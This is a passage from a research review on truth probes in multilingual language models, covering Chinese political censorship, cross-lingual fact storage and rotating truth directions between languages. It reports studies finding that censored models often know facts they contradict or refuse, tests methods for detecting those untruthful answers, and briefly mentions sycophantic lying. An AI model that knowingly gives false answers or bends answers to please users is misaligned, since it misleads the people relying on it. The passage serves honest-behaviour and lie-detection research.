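These audits measure which answer is more flattering, and either answer could be the accurate one. The repeat also leaves out every question that a model refused to answer in either language (22.5 percent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro), so refusals need a separate explanation.

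### Facts that a model knows but withholds

Chinese regulations require developers to restrict political content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the prompts were in Chinese, the four models from China refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the five American models less than 3 percent. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups narrowed on less sensitive topics.

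If Chinese text alone caused the refusals, they should depend mostly on the prompt language. Still, Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation is the cause. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region also affects its choice of training text. A Chinese company's model may therefore have learned more from Chinese sources.

A model's refusal or false answer doesn't show whether it knows the truth. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Its developer may have trained it to avoid the real answer, or it may have been guessing, since censors have removed a lot of sensitive material from the Chinese web.

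*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, March 2026) found that Chinese models have learned many of the facts they get wrong. It mainly tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers kept the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

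The researchers took the correct answers from an American model, GPT-4.1-mini. They asked it each question 20 times, split its answers into separate facts and discarded any that appeared fewer than three times. More than 1,500 facts remained after Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them.

Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of these facts in 36.6 percent of its answers and refused to answer only 6.4 percent of the time. But across ten answers to each question, it stated 68.8 percent of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, did so for only 26.5 percent. Its share rose to 73.2 percent after further training on examples that encouraged honesty in general. Those examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have known most of the additional facts. The questions were in English, and English accounts of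 the Tiananmen killings are plentiful, so a lack of suitable text is unlikely to explain many of the false answers.

Casademunt and colleagues then tested ways to detect the false answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers a method catches and the share of truthful answers it accepts. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
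|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model judges its own answer, presented as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| A linear probe reads the censored model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The second row shows that a model that writes a false answer can usually classify that answer as false. A model's answer to an open question can therefore differ from its verdict on a statement. Researchers comparing a probe with the model's read-out should use the verdict and record the open answer separately.

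Unlike the truth probes in earlier sections, this probe learned to distinguish two instructions rather than true sentences from false ones. In each of its 306 training pairs, the model gave the same sentence, such as a true statement about blue whales, once after the user asked for accurate information and once after the user asked for inaccurate information. Casademunt and colleagues take the probe's success on the censored topics as further evidence that the models represent which of their statements are true.

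That is plausible, but the probe may have picked up something else that accompanies dishonesty, such as guarded wording. In Qwen3-32B, it flagged 86 percent of the untruthful answers but also 43 percent of the truthful ones. The probe also wasn't completely independent of the censored topics, because the researchers chose its training instructions partly by how well it did on answers to their ten tuning questions.

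A probe trained directly on political claims could also learn to detect alignment with the Chinese government instead of truth. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a feature in the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that correspond to such alignment. If every false statement in the training set is an official Chinese claim, the probe can score well by treating such a feature as a sign of falsehood. The set should therefore include true statements that the government promotes and false ones that it rejects.

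### Separating suppression from learned consensus

A false answer in Chinese may come from a local claim the model has learned, from suppression, or from a gap in its knowledge. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

| Test | Learned local claim | Suppression | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model in English | The answer often changes | The false answer or refusal often remains | The answer is correct if English text supplied the fact |
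| Ask other countries' models in Chinese | They lean the same way | They refuse much less | They often have the same gap |
| Ask the question many times | The same claim keeps returning | Some answers are correct | The wrong answers vary |
| Score the false claim with a truth probe | The score may be high | The score should stay low | The score should be near the middle |

None of these tests is decisive on its own, and a model can have more than one problem. Suppression may also alter the activations that the probe reads, so a high score wouldn't prove that the model had learned the claim from text. The comparison with English can also mislead, because a model may work less well in any other language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) addresses this by adding French as a third language. A change that appears in Chinese but not in French is more likely to be related to China.

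Traditional Chinese is an even closer comparison, since people in Taiwan and Hong Kong use it to write much the same language outside the mainland's system of censorship. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) define "censorship bias" as the effect of training a model on text that has passed through state censorship. They gave seven American models the same prompts in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. According to Lantern's summary, every model showed the bias on at least one measure, and answers in Simplified Chinese tended to be more neutral and closer to censored text. Testing a truth probe in both scripts would compare two communities using almost the same wording, which would avoid many translation problems.

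### Belief, doctrine and the text a model learns from

The equation for a probe's score defines local consensus as the share of a language's speakers who accept a statement. The evidence from China suggests that this may be the wrong quantity. It describes public belief, which surveys try to measure. Public belief can differ from official doctrine, which is what the government says, and from text frequency, which is how often the training text asserts a claim rather than denying it. Belief and doctrine can influence a model only by affecting the text it learns from, including the examples and feedback that developers use in later training.

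What people write can differ a great deal from what they believe. They may privately doubt a slogan that appears on millions of pages, and they may remember an event that censors have almost erased from the web. In both cases, a model trained on local text would follow what people wrote.

The local consensus score should therefore be how often a claim appears in text in the prompt language. Surveys are still useful for finding claims on which communities might differ, and as a rough substitute when nobody can examine the text. Official doctrine should be a separate variable, because it helps predict which answers a developer may have suppressed.

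To estimate text frequency, a researcher would ideally search the model's own training data. If that isn't public, an open dataset such as CulturaX or FineWeb can stand in. For each claim, the researcher would find passages on the subject in each language and have native speakers label a sample of them as asserting the claim, denying it or doing neither. An article that repeats a myth to debunk it counts as a denial. The score is the number of assertions divided by the total number of assertions and denials.

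Each copy of an article should be counted if it was in the training data. Removing articles repeated across FineWeb's crawls would reduce Li and colleagues' dataset from 118 million articles to 58 million, but a model trained on all the crawls would learn from the repeats too.

An invented count for the poverty statement shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell between 1997 and 2017 according to 300 Chinese passages, and rose according to 20. In English, 400 passages report a fall and 100 a rise. Economists or journalists, who know more about the subject than the general public, might have written most of these passages.

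| Measure of local consensus | Chinese | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents with an opinion who are right | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Passages taking a position that are right (invented) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

A probe that exactly follows the text in each language would score the true statement 0.94 in Chinese and 0.80 in English. Dividing the 0.14 gap by the survey difference gives b = 0.33, which makes the probe seem a third as sensitive to local consensus as it is. Dividing by the difference in the text gives the correct value of 1.

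The statement would also be a much weaker test if most English text were correct on this point, because a probe that follows pooled consensus would then score it as true. Before relying on any such statement, researchers should check that the error is common in English text as well as among the English-speaking public.

Frequency may not be enough to predict what a model learns. In one experiment, Krestnikov kept correct and wrong answers equally common but varied whether the model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. When it could, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 5 points above the level that frequency predicts to 7 points below it. Scripted news, which repeats the same phrases, may likewise have more influence than its frequency suggests. Waight and colleagues found that scripted articles had a larger effect than the same number of unscripted ones,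 although the two also differed in content. A researcher could test whether measuring how uniformly each claim is worded improves the predictions.

### Truth labels from another language model

Casademunt and colleagues reasonably took their facts from GPT-4.1-mini, since they needed many facts about well-documented events and a second model checked them. But GPT-4.1-mini's score of 94 out of 100 is weaker evidence of its honesty than it seems, because the facts came from its own answers.

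The method is riskier for separating truth from consensus. A fact must appear in at least three of 20 answers, but the model might repeat a popular misconception that often too. Gemini was probably trained on much of the same English text, so it could approve the same mistake. The truth labels for those items would then reflect the pooled consensus, as they would if the labellers were people who all shared one community's beliefs.

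An American model isn't necessarily a neutral reference either. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on AI models and Chinese censorship, describes a test in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten models, most of them American, to produce criticism of political leaders. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries, although two of the American models refused none. This suggests that a reference model may leave out facts about some governments more often than others. It doesn't discredit GPT-4.1-mini's answers, because refusing to write criticism is different from getting a fact wrong. Since American models answer more favourably about China in Chinese, the labels could also depend on the language in which researchers question the reference model.

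A safer approach is to use models to suggest claims and use other evidence to label them. Researchers could collect claims in Chinese and English from several developers' models, then check each one against court records, photographs, census data or a government's own admissions. Claims about matters such as Taiwan's rightful status would still need one of the policies for contested claims.

Checking a random sample would estimate the overall error rate, but might not show whether the errors are concentrated in the claims the test depends on. If 2 percent of 1,500 labels were wrong, and the set contained only 40 claims on which English text is usually wrong, most of the 30 errors could be among those 40, because two models trained on English text are most likely to make the same mistake there. The test needs those claims to tell truth from pooled consensus, so researchers should check all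 40 by hand.

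## Small models trained on two artificial languages: when facts are stored separately

A multilingual model trained on Russian and English accounts of the invention of radio could store one record for all its languages or a separate record for each. With a single record, a claim should score about the same in every language, whether or not the record is right. Separate records can contain different answers, and a probe trained in one language may fail in the other. Real languages differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to trace how either arrangement arises in a commercial model. Two research groups have therefore trained small models on artificial languages, where they control every sentence.

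### Invented people in two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million parameters on facts about when and where invented people were born and died. Each "language" was a set of sentence templates made of random words, and the two languages shared only names, cities and years. The equivalent in real languages would be "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin".

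The researchers varied the share of facts that appeared in both languages from 0 to 30 percent. Each of the other facts appeared in only one language, and the researchers tested whether the model could complete it in the other. The models recalled over 99 percent of facts in the language they had learned them in, even with templates they had not seen for those facts. Recall in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

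To find out why, Blum and colleagues compared the activations just before the city or year. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The models that transferred facts poorly went through an early phase of training in which two sentences had similar activations mainly because they were in the same language, whatever their content. A "language unification score" measures how far a model avoids this:

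unification score = average over facts of [similarity(X, Y) / similarity(X, X)]

Here X is the set of activations for one fact's sentences in one language, and Y is the set for the same fact in the other language. The numerator is the average similarity between languages, and the denominator is the average similarity within one. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the fact scores 0.75. A score of 1 means translating the sentence changes the activation no more than rewording it does.

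Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with recall between languages, even though the score was computed from facts the model had read in both languages and recall was tested on facts it had read in only one. But the runs with more facts in both languages also had better recall, so the correlation alone doesn't show that shared representations cause transfer. A high score also doesn't always mean that the model has learned shared representations. An untrained model scores about 1, because its activations differ no more between languages than within one.

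### What drives the languages apart

Blum and colleagues trace this separate storage to two properties of the training text. A language is informative if knowing it helps predict the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. It is extractable if it is easy to recognise, as Greek is by its alphabet. A model that learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts tends to store them separately.

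One experiment varied informativeness by adding new people to a dataset in which few facts appeared in both languages. Suppose 30 people born in Bern appear in language A and 20 in language B. The balanced version adds ten more people born in Bern to B, so "Bern" is equally common in both. The imbalanced version adds the same ten people to A, which makes "Bern" a stronger sign of A. Recall between languages was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing improved it even when no fact appeared in both languages, so the improvement can't have come from translated facts.

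Changing the form of the text changed extractability, or how easily the two languages could be told apart. When each word was one token, almost any token identified the language. Splitting words into letters made the languages harder to tell apart and improved recall in one language of facts learned in the other. Putting one language in capitals undid part of the improvement, although the facts were the same.

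Real models show signs of the same effect. In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent the model's factual answers were between that language and English. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because languages that share tokens with English are often similar to it in many other ways. It still suggests that Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, is less likely than Chinese or Russian to have records separate from those for English.

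### Disputed claims make language informative

No facts in Blum and colleagues' data conflicted. Each person had the same birthplace in both languages. The conclusions below about disputed claims are therefore inferences from their results.

When the prevailing answer to a question depends on the language, knowing the language helps a model predict the answer. Suppose languages A and B have equal numbers of passages about a claim, and 90 percent of those in A assert it but only 10 percent of those in B do. A model that ignores the language has one bit of uncertainty about whether a passage asserts the claim. Knowing the language cuts this to 0.47 bits. If A supplies nine tenths of the passages, the average saving falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21, and most of it comes from the passages in B, where a model that predicted A's answer would usually be wrong.

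The pressure to store facts separately also lasts longer for disputed claims than it did in the experiment. There, the language helped the model guess where a person was born only until it had learned the answer. The language's influence on the activations grew quickly in an imbalanced model and then shrank, though it remained larger than in a balanced one. With a disputed claim, the language stays useful because the name and the question aren't enough to predict what the text will say. Claims whose consensus answer differs between languages are therefore among the most likely to get separate representations.

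A model may not store a disputed claim separately for each language. It could represent the claim the same way in both and take the language into account only when it chooses an answer. A few disputed claims may also be too small a part of the training text to affect how the model stores everything else.

That last possibility creates a problem for the test, because a model could share undisputed facts between languages while storing disputed ones separately. One of Blum and colleagues' models recalled both years and cities perfectly within each language, but across languages it recalled only years perfectly. A probe's success at carrying over undisputed facts may therefore be weak evidence of how it will treat disputed ones. A better control is an undisputed fact that appears much more often in one language than in the other, such as the icebreaker Yermak's rescue of the fishermen. Researchers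 could also compute the unification score separately for disputed and control items, using several wordings of each.

### Shared space, unrelated directions

Facts can also be partly shared between languages. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) taught a one-layer model the same sums, modulo 113, in two languages with no tokens in common. The activations for the answers lay in almost the same eight-dimensional subspace in both languages, with an overlap of 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. Yet the vectors for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of only 0.015.

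This happens because sums alone don't determine which word in one language matches which in the other. If 3 + 4 = 7, then 6 + 8 = 14, so doubling every number in language B leaves all its sums correct. When the model also had to pick the larger of two numbers, doubling no longer worked, because it can change their order (on this clock, 60 doubled is 7). Similarity between matching answers then rose to 0.843.

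As expected, this affected how well classifiers transferred between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a linear classifier in one language to recognise sums equal to zero and tested it in the other. It was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance, when the model had been trained only on addition, and 76 percent of the time when training had included the larger-number task. A truth probe that fails in a second language could likewise be using the right subspace but the wrong direction within it, which is one reason to measure the rotation between languages directly.

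Riemenschneider and Frank expect rarely mentioned things and languages with little text to align less reliably, because the model sees too few of the relations needed to identify them. Obscure disputed claims would then be at a double disadvantage.

### How true statements that occur together can produce a truth direction

None of these models had to tell truth from falsehood. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model did, in effect, because each of its training examples contained two facts that were either both correct or both random. If a share ρ of the examples is true and there are very many possible answers, recognising a true example reduces the uncertainty about the second answer by

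H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is one bit when half the examples are true and only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are, but even the smaller saving was enough to produce a truth direction. With 99 percent true examples, the model had memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500.

The simplest version of the model retrieves the answer it has stored for the first subject and adds it, with opposite sign, to the answer in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector. The model then rescales every vector to a standard length, which stretches short vectors more. This amplifies the prediction for the second subject, so the model predicts with high confidence after a true statement and low confidence after a false one. The rescaling also makes true and false statements linearly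 separable. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this simple model they would not be linearly separable without it.

A full-size model shows some of the same behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, the correct ending to a statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations along the truth direction made the correct ending more likely again. These results fit the theory but don't show that Llama acquired its truth direction in this way.

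### "True" or "believed here"

The mechanism compares a statement with the model's stored answer, so in a multilingual model the result depends largely on which answer the model retrieves in each language. Suppose an invented person, Ada Lind, was born in Bern. Text in language A gives the right city, but most text in language B gives Graz.

If nearly all writers in B say Graz and their other errors are random slips, then careful texts in B will contain "Graz". Training would reward a "believed here" direction in each language, with Bern scoring high in A and Graz in B. The two directions could even be identical while the records are separate, because the model might make the same comparison in both languages but look up different answers. A probe trained in A would then transfer perfectly to B on undisputed facts but follow the local consensus on disputed ones.

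A shared truth direction would cover Ada Lind's birthplace only if the writers in B who say Bern were also more accurate about ordinary facts, perhaps because they are specialists. "Bern" would then predict that the rest of the text is right, so grouping it with other true statements would improve the model's predictions, even though Bern is the rarer answer in B.

Both kinds of direction could arise if the writers in B form camps. Say 80 percent repeat every local error, 20 percent repeat none, and the two camps are equally reliable about everything else. Seeing which side a writer takes on one disputed claim then removes 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next. Ordinary facts don't reveal the writer's camp, so the model would need a direction for camp in addition to the one for truth.

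| Pattern in language B's text | Direction that training would favour | Likely score in B for "Ada Lind was born in Bern" |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone says Graz, and other errors are random | "Believed here", possibly along the same line as in A | Low |
| Writers who say Bern are also more accurate elsewhere | Shared truth | Higher, if the link is strong |
| Camps differ only on disputed claims | Truth and "believed here" separately | Low if the model still retrieves Graz |

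A probe trained on undisputed facts could miss the camp direction. To look for it, researchers could train a second probe on half of the disputed claims, labelled by the side they support and balanced between true and false, and test it on the other half.

These predictions stretch the theory, because Ravfogel and colleagues' false answers were random. Krestnikov's learnable errors are closer to a shared local belief. Even when a model with 474 million parameters could predict which wrong answer a problem would get, it gave the correct answer 65 percent of the combined probability of the two. So predictable errors don't simply displace the truth, at least in arithmetic, where a model can work out the right answer. But Ada Lind's birthplace can't be derived that way, and the language of a text can indicate that an error is coming, which nothing in Krestnikov's problems did.

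Combining the two set-ups would test this directly. Researchers could write Ravfogel and colleagues' paired examples in Blum and colleagues' two languages, giving a tenth of the people a different birthplace in each language. They would train a truth probe on the rest and see which birthplace it favours for that tenth in each language. They could produce each row of the table by varying how consistently the writers in B repeat the local errors.

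### Whether large models use an English-centred space

Some evidence from large models appears to favour shared records centred on English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which word it would produce. When the models were writing Mandarin, the logit lens showed the English equivalent for 41 percent of words in Aya-23, the most multilingual of the four models tested, and 71 percent in Gemma 2.

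Schut and colleagues also steered models toward a topic by adding a vector to their activations. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the language the model was writing in. In another test, they took a question about a capital city, asked it in two languages, and blended the model's activations for the two versions. The answers stayed about as accurate, which suggests the model represents the fact in compatible ways in both languages.

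If such a space held a single answer to every question, mostly learned from English text, probes would tend to follow pooled consensus. But the English words may come partly from the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with two other ways of identifying an activation's language. One was a "tuned lens", which first corrects for differences between layers, and the other was a distance-based method, which finds the language whose typical activations are nearest. On the same activations, the plain logit lens leaned most towards English, while the other two favoured the languages of the task. The decoding methods also agreed poorly with the distance-based one throughout the training of the two models tracked.

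Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which method is right, since nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. Their criticism weakens the word counts more than the steering results, which don't rely on the logit lens. Still, English vectors might work better simply because a model with more English training represents topics more cleanly in English.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) offer a way to separate an English signal from English content. They took passages that a 34-layer Gemma 3 model translated well between one pair of languages and badly between another, and copied a single activation from the successful run into the failing one. When the successful translation was into English, copying at layer 16 switched most outputs to English. An activation from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the signal at that layer specified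 the output language rather than the passage's content.

Content became available one layer later. On a reading test with four options, the model's activation was replaced with one from the same question in a language where it had answered correctly. Accuracy was 22 percent when this was done at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. Activations from other questions left accuracy near chance. An activation can therefore encode English as the language without encoding anything that English speakers believe.

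A model can develop a shared space without training on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke its activations down into features and measured how evenly each feature was active across languages. The features were most multilingual in the middle layers, as they were in models trained mostly on English.

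But a shared space doesn't guarantee that a fact learned in one language is available in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text after removing every sentence that named the subjects of 500 facts. They then asked the model in Persian to pick the right answer from close alternatives. Most of the facts it had learned in English did not transfer, and those about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly transferred at all.

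Blum and colleagues' account would predict this for languages with different scripts, although Oji and colleagues trained on the languages one after the other and used a model with only 572 million parameters. It also suggests another explanation for the result on capital cities. A large model has probably been trained on text that gives the capital of Canada in every major language, so the compatible representations may come from learning the same answer several times. For a disputed claim, the model would have learned a different answer from the text in each language.

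## One set of claims in eight languages: whether the truth direction rotates

Before testing a probe on disputed claims, a researcher needs to know whether the truth direction found in English also works in Arabic or Chinese. Ahmad and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on this question, although they did not set out to answer it. They gave eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Probes could usually tell true claims from false ones, even in languages where the model's answers were poor. Rotating each language's activations to line up with the English ones made the models' answers more accurate.

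### The model's answer and the probe's

The model was asked, in the claim's language, whether the claim was true or false, and told to answer with the English word TRUE or FALSE. The read-out was the difference between the model's scores for those two words. Using the same answer words in every language makes the read-outs easier to compare, but it may handicap languages whose text rarely contains English words.

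Ahmad and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe for each language on half of the claims and tested it on the other half. The table compares the AUROC of the two methods.

| Model and language | Read-out | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, English | 0.857 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3B, Arabic | 0.523 | 0.871 |
| Average of eight models, English | 0.870 | 0.935 |
| Average of eight models, other languages | 0.823 | 0.910 |

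In Arabic, Llama-3B's answers were little better than guessing, but its activations still separated most true claims from false ones.

On average, English's lead of 0.046 has two parts. The probe scored 0.026 lower outside English, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to weaker encoding of truth. The read-out trailed the probe by 0.066 in English and by 0.086 elsewhere, so poorer read-out accounts for about another 0.021. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The proportions differ between models. In Llama-3B, about three quarters of English's lead comes from the read-out, while in Qwen-32B English has almost no lead.

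The split is approximate. The averages appear to leave out Arabic for one model, DeepSeek-67B, whose read-out in Arabic was only 0.642. Including it would widen English's lead to about 0.050. The probe also has an advantage over the read-out because it is trained on 750 labelled claims built on the same templates as the test claims. It could learn, for example, that certain names appear mostly in true claims. None of the study's eleven controls measures how well a classifier could do from the wording alone, which is the baseline Garg recommends.

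A software fault almost led Ahmad and colleagues to greatly overstate the difference between languages. The first tokeniser they loaded for DeepSeek-67B silently deleted all non-Latin text, which left every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt empty. The read-out scored 0.501 in Chinese and 0.517 in Russian with this tokeniser, compared with 0.855 and 0.876 with a working one. Anyone comparing languages can catch this fault by converting the tokens back into text and checking that the prompt is still there.

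### How the correction works

Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the activations in each language contain much the same information but are oriented differently, and that the model's output step is suited to the English orientation. They illustrate this with an invented model whose activations have three numbers and whose output step uses only the first. The four claims in the table are the same in both languages.

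| Claim | English activation | Arabic activation | Arabic, minus its average | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, the first number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones, so the read-out classifies every claim correctly. In Arabic, the first number can be 4 or 6 for both true and false claims, so the read-out does no better than chance. The second number in the Arabic activations still separates the claims, since it is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones.

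The correction subtracts the average Arabic activation, (5, 5, 0), rotates the result by 90 degrees and adds the average English activation, which here is zero. In general, for an activation h in language l, it computes

corrected h = (h − average in l) × R + average in English

where R is the rotation. To find R, put the Arabic activations, with their average subtracted, in the rows of a matrix A. Put the English activations for the same claims, treated the same way, in the rows of B. The best rotation is the one that makes AR as close as possible to B:

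minimise ‖AR − B‖² over all R with RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I means that R can turn or reflect the activations but can't stretch them or discard anything. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published an exact solution in 1966. Because R doesn't change lengths, the quantity to be minimised equals ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 × trace(RᵀM), where M = AᵀB. Only the last term depends on R. Any matrix can be written as M = USVᵀ, a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Dropping the stretch gives the answer:

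R = UVᵀ

In the example, M has −4 in its first row and second column, 16 in its second row and first column, and zeros elsewhere. Removing the stretch factors 4 and 16 leaves −1 and 1, so R maps (x, y, z) to (y, −x, z). It maps (−1, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), the English activation for the same claim.

In the real models, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the rotations on 750 claims and applied them at up to three layers, which they chose separately for each model and language. They used truth labels to choose the layers but not to fit the rotations.

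The read-out improved in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and the average gap between English and the other languages fell from 0.046 to 0.011. But the two smallest models gained about 0.10 on average, while the other six gained only about 0.015. Scores in Arabic remained poor in two models, at 0.674 in Mistral-7B and 0.658 in DeepSeek-67B.

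With the correction, Mistral-7B's score in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896, well above its English score of 0.834. If the correction simply turned Portuguese activations into English ones, the score should have risen only to roughly the English level. Part of the difference may come from choosing the layers by their scores, which was not done for English.

### What the controls rule out

Each control changes one part of the correction. These scores are averages over all eight models and seven languages, including DeepSeek-67B's Arabic, so the baseline is 0.820 instead of 0.823.

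| Correction | Read-out AUROC outside English |
|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| None | 0.820 |
| Fitted rotation at an arbitrary layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted on scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

The random rotation shows that disturbing the activations doesn't help by itself. Ahmad and colleagues scrambled the pairs by matching each claim with the translation of a different claim before fitting the rotation. The resulting sharp drop shows that the correction depends on pairing each claim with its own translation, not just on the overall shape of each language's activations.

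The unconstrained map, which can stretch activations as well as rotate them, made the answers worse. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the restriction to rotations is responsible for the gain. The restriction does help with only 750 pairs and at least 3,072 numbers per activation, because an unrestricted map has far more free parameters than the data can determine. With many more pairs, the unconstrained map might do as well or better, so the result doesn't establish that languages differ only by a rotation.

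A shift alone would have no effect in the three-number example, because it moves true and false claims by the same amount. In the real models, however, it achieved 43 percent of the full gain. The corrected activations pass through later layers, which are nonlinear, so moving them all by the same amount can change how well those layers separate true claims from false ones.

The later layers also make the gain harder to interpret. Paired claims share their subject, object and relation as well as their truth value, so better alignment could help the model work out which places a claim mentions and retrieve the right fact about them, without changing how it represents truth. To help tell these explanations apart, a researcher could scramble the pairs only among claims with the same label, so that each true Arabic claim is matched with a different true English claim. If most of the gain survived,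 aligning truth would be enough to explain it. If the gain disappeared, the correction would depend on aligning the content.

### Rotating all the activations and rotating the truth direction

Finding a rotation that maps one language's activations onto another's doesn't show that the truth direction rotates. Suppose that in both English and Arabic, true and false claims differ only in the third coordinate of their activations, while the first two coordinates rotate by 90 degrees between the languages. The fitted rotation would be large, but the English truth direction would still separate true from false claims in Arabic.

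Conversely, a rotation could fit two languages well overall and still get the truth direction wrong, because the Procrustes method mostly fits the directions along which activations vary most. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that true and false statements were mixed together along those directions in Llama-70B, and separated along directions with less variation.

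The size of the rotation, R, doesn't show whether the truth direction rotates either, because with only 750 pairs, a huge number of rotations fit equally well. Ahmad and colleagues measured how far R was from no rotation, on a scale where a random rotation in Llama-3B would score 78.4. The rotation they used scored 76.5 on average, so it looked almost random. When they instead picked the equally good rotation closest to no rotation, the score fell to 38.7, but the read-out's AUROC changed by only 0.0003.

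They also withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper, that the read-out fails outside English because the truth direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction the output step reads. The angle they measured was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English, where the read-out works. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. The read-out depends on the gap between the average scores of true and false claims, relative to the spread of scores within each group. If the averages are 100 units apart along the truth direction and the spread along the read-out direction is 1 unit, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gap of 5 units in the scores, five times the spread.

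The direct test is to train a probe in English and use it in another language. Ahmad and colleagues trained a new probe in each language and don't report testing any probe outside its own. Their rotation would make such a test more informative. If w is the English truth direction, using it on rotated Arabic activations is the same as using the direction Rw on the original ones, apart from an offset. In the three-number example, w is (1, 0, 0) and Rw is (0, 1, 0), which is the direction that separates the Arabic claims. A researcher could compare the AUROC of three probes on undisputed Arabic claims:

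| English direction w | Rotated direction Rw | Arabic probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The English direction already works in Arabic |
| Low | High | High | The truth direction turns with the rest of the activations |
| Low | Low | High | The truth direction changes in a way the rotation misses |
| Low | Low | Low | That layer encodes truth poorly in Arabic |

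Jayabahu likewise recommends testing one fixed direction under every condition, and reporting its results alongside those of newly trained probes, before concluding that a representation has changed. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) makes a similar comparison between probes trained on English, on several languages together and on the target language. These probes predict whether a model will answer a question successfully.

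The probe trained on several languages is most useful when the English probe fails to transfer. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all kinds of truth and lying together worked well on all of them. So if an English probe failed on Korean, the two languages might still share a truth direction that English data alone isn't enough to find.

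### Comparing the directions themselves

Researchers can also compare two probes by measuring the angle between their directions, without testing either probe on the other's language. Li, Zhao and colleagues did this for 16 languages and five Qwen and Gemma models in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024). They used Google Translate on Marks and Tegmark's 1,496 statements about cities and on 1,000 hotel reviews labelled positive or negative, then trained a probe in each language at each layer.

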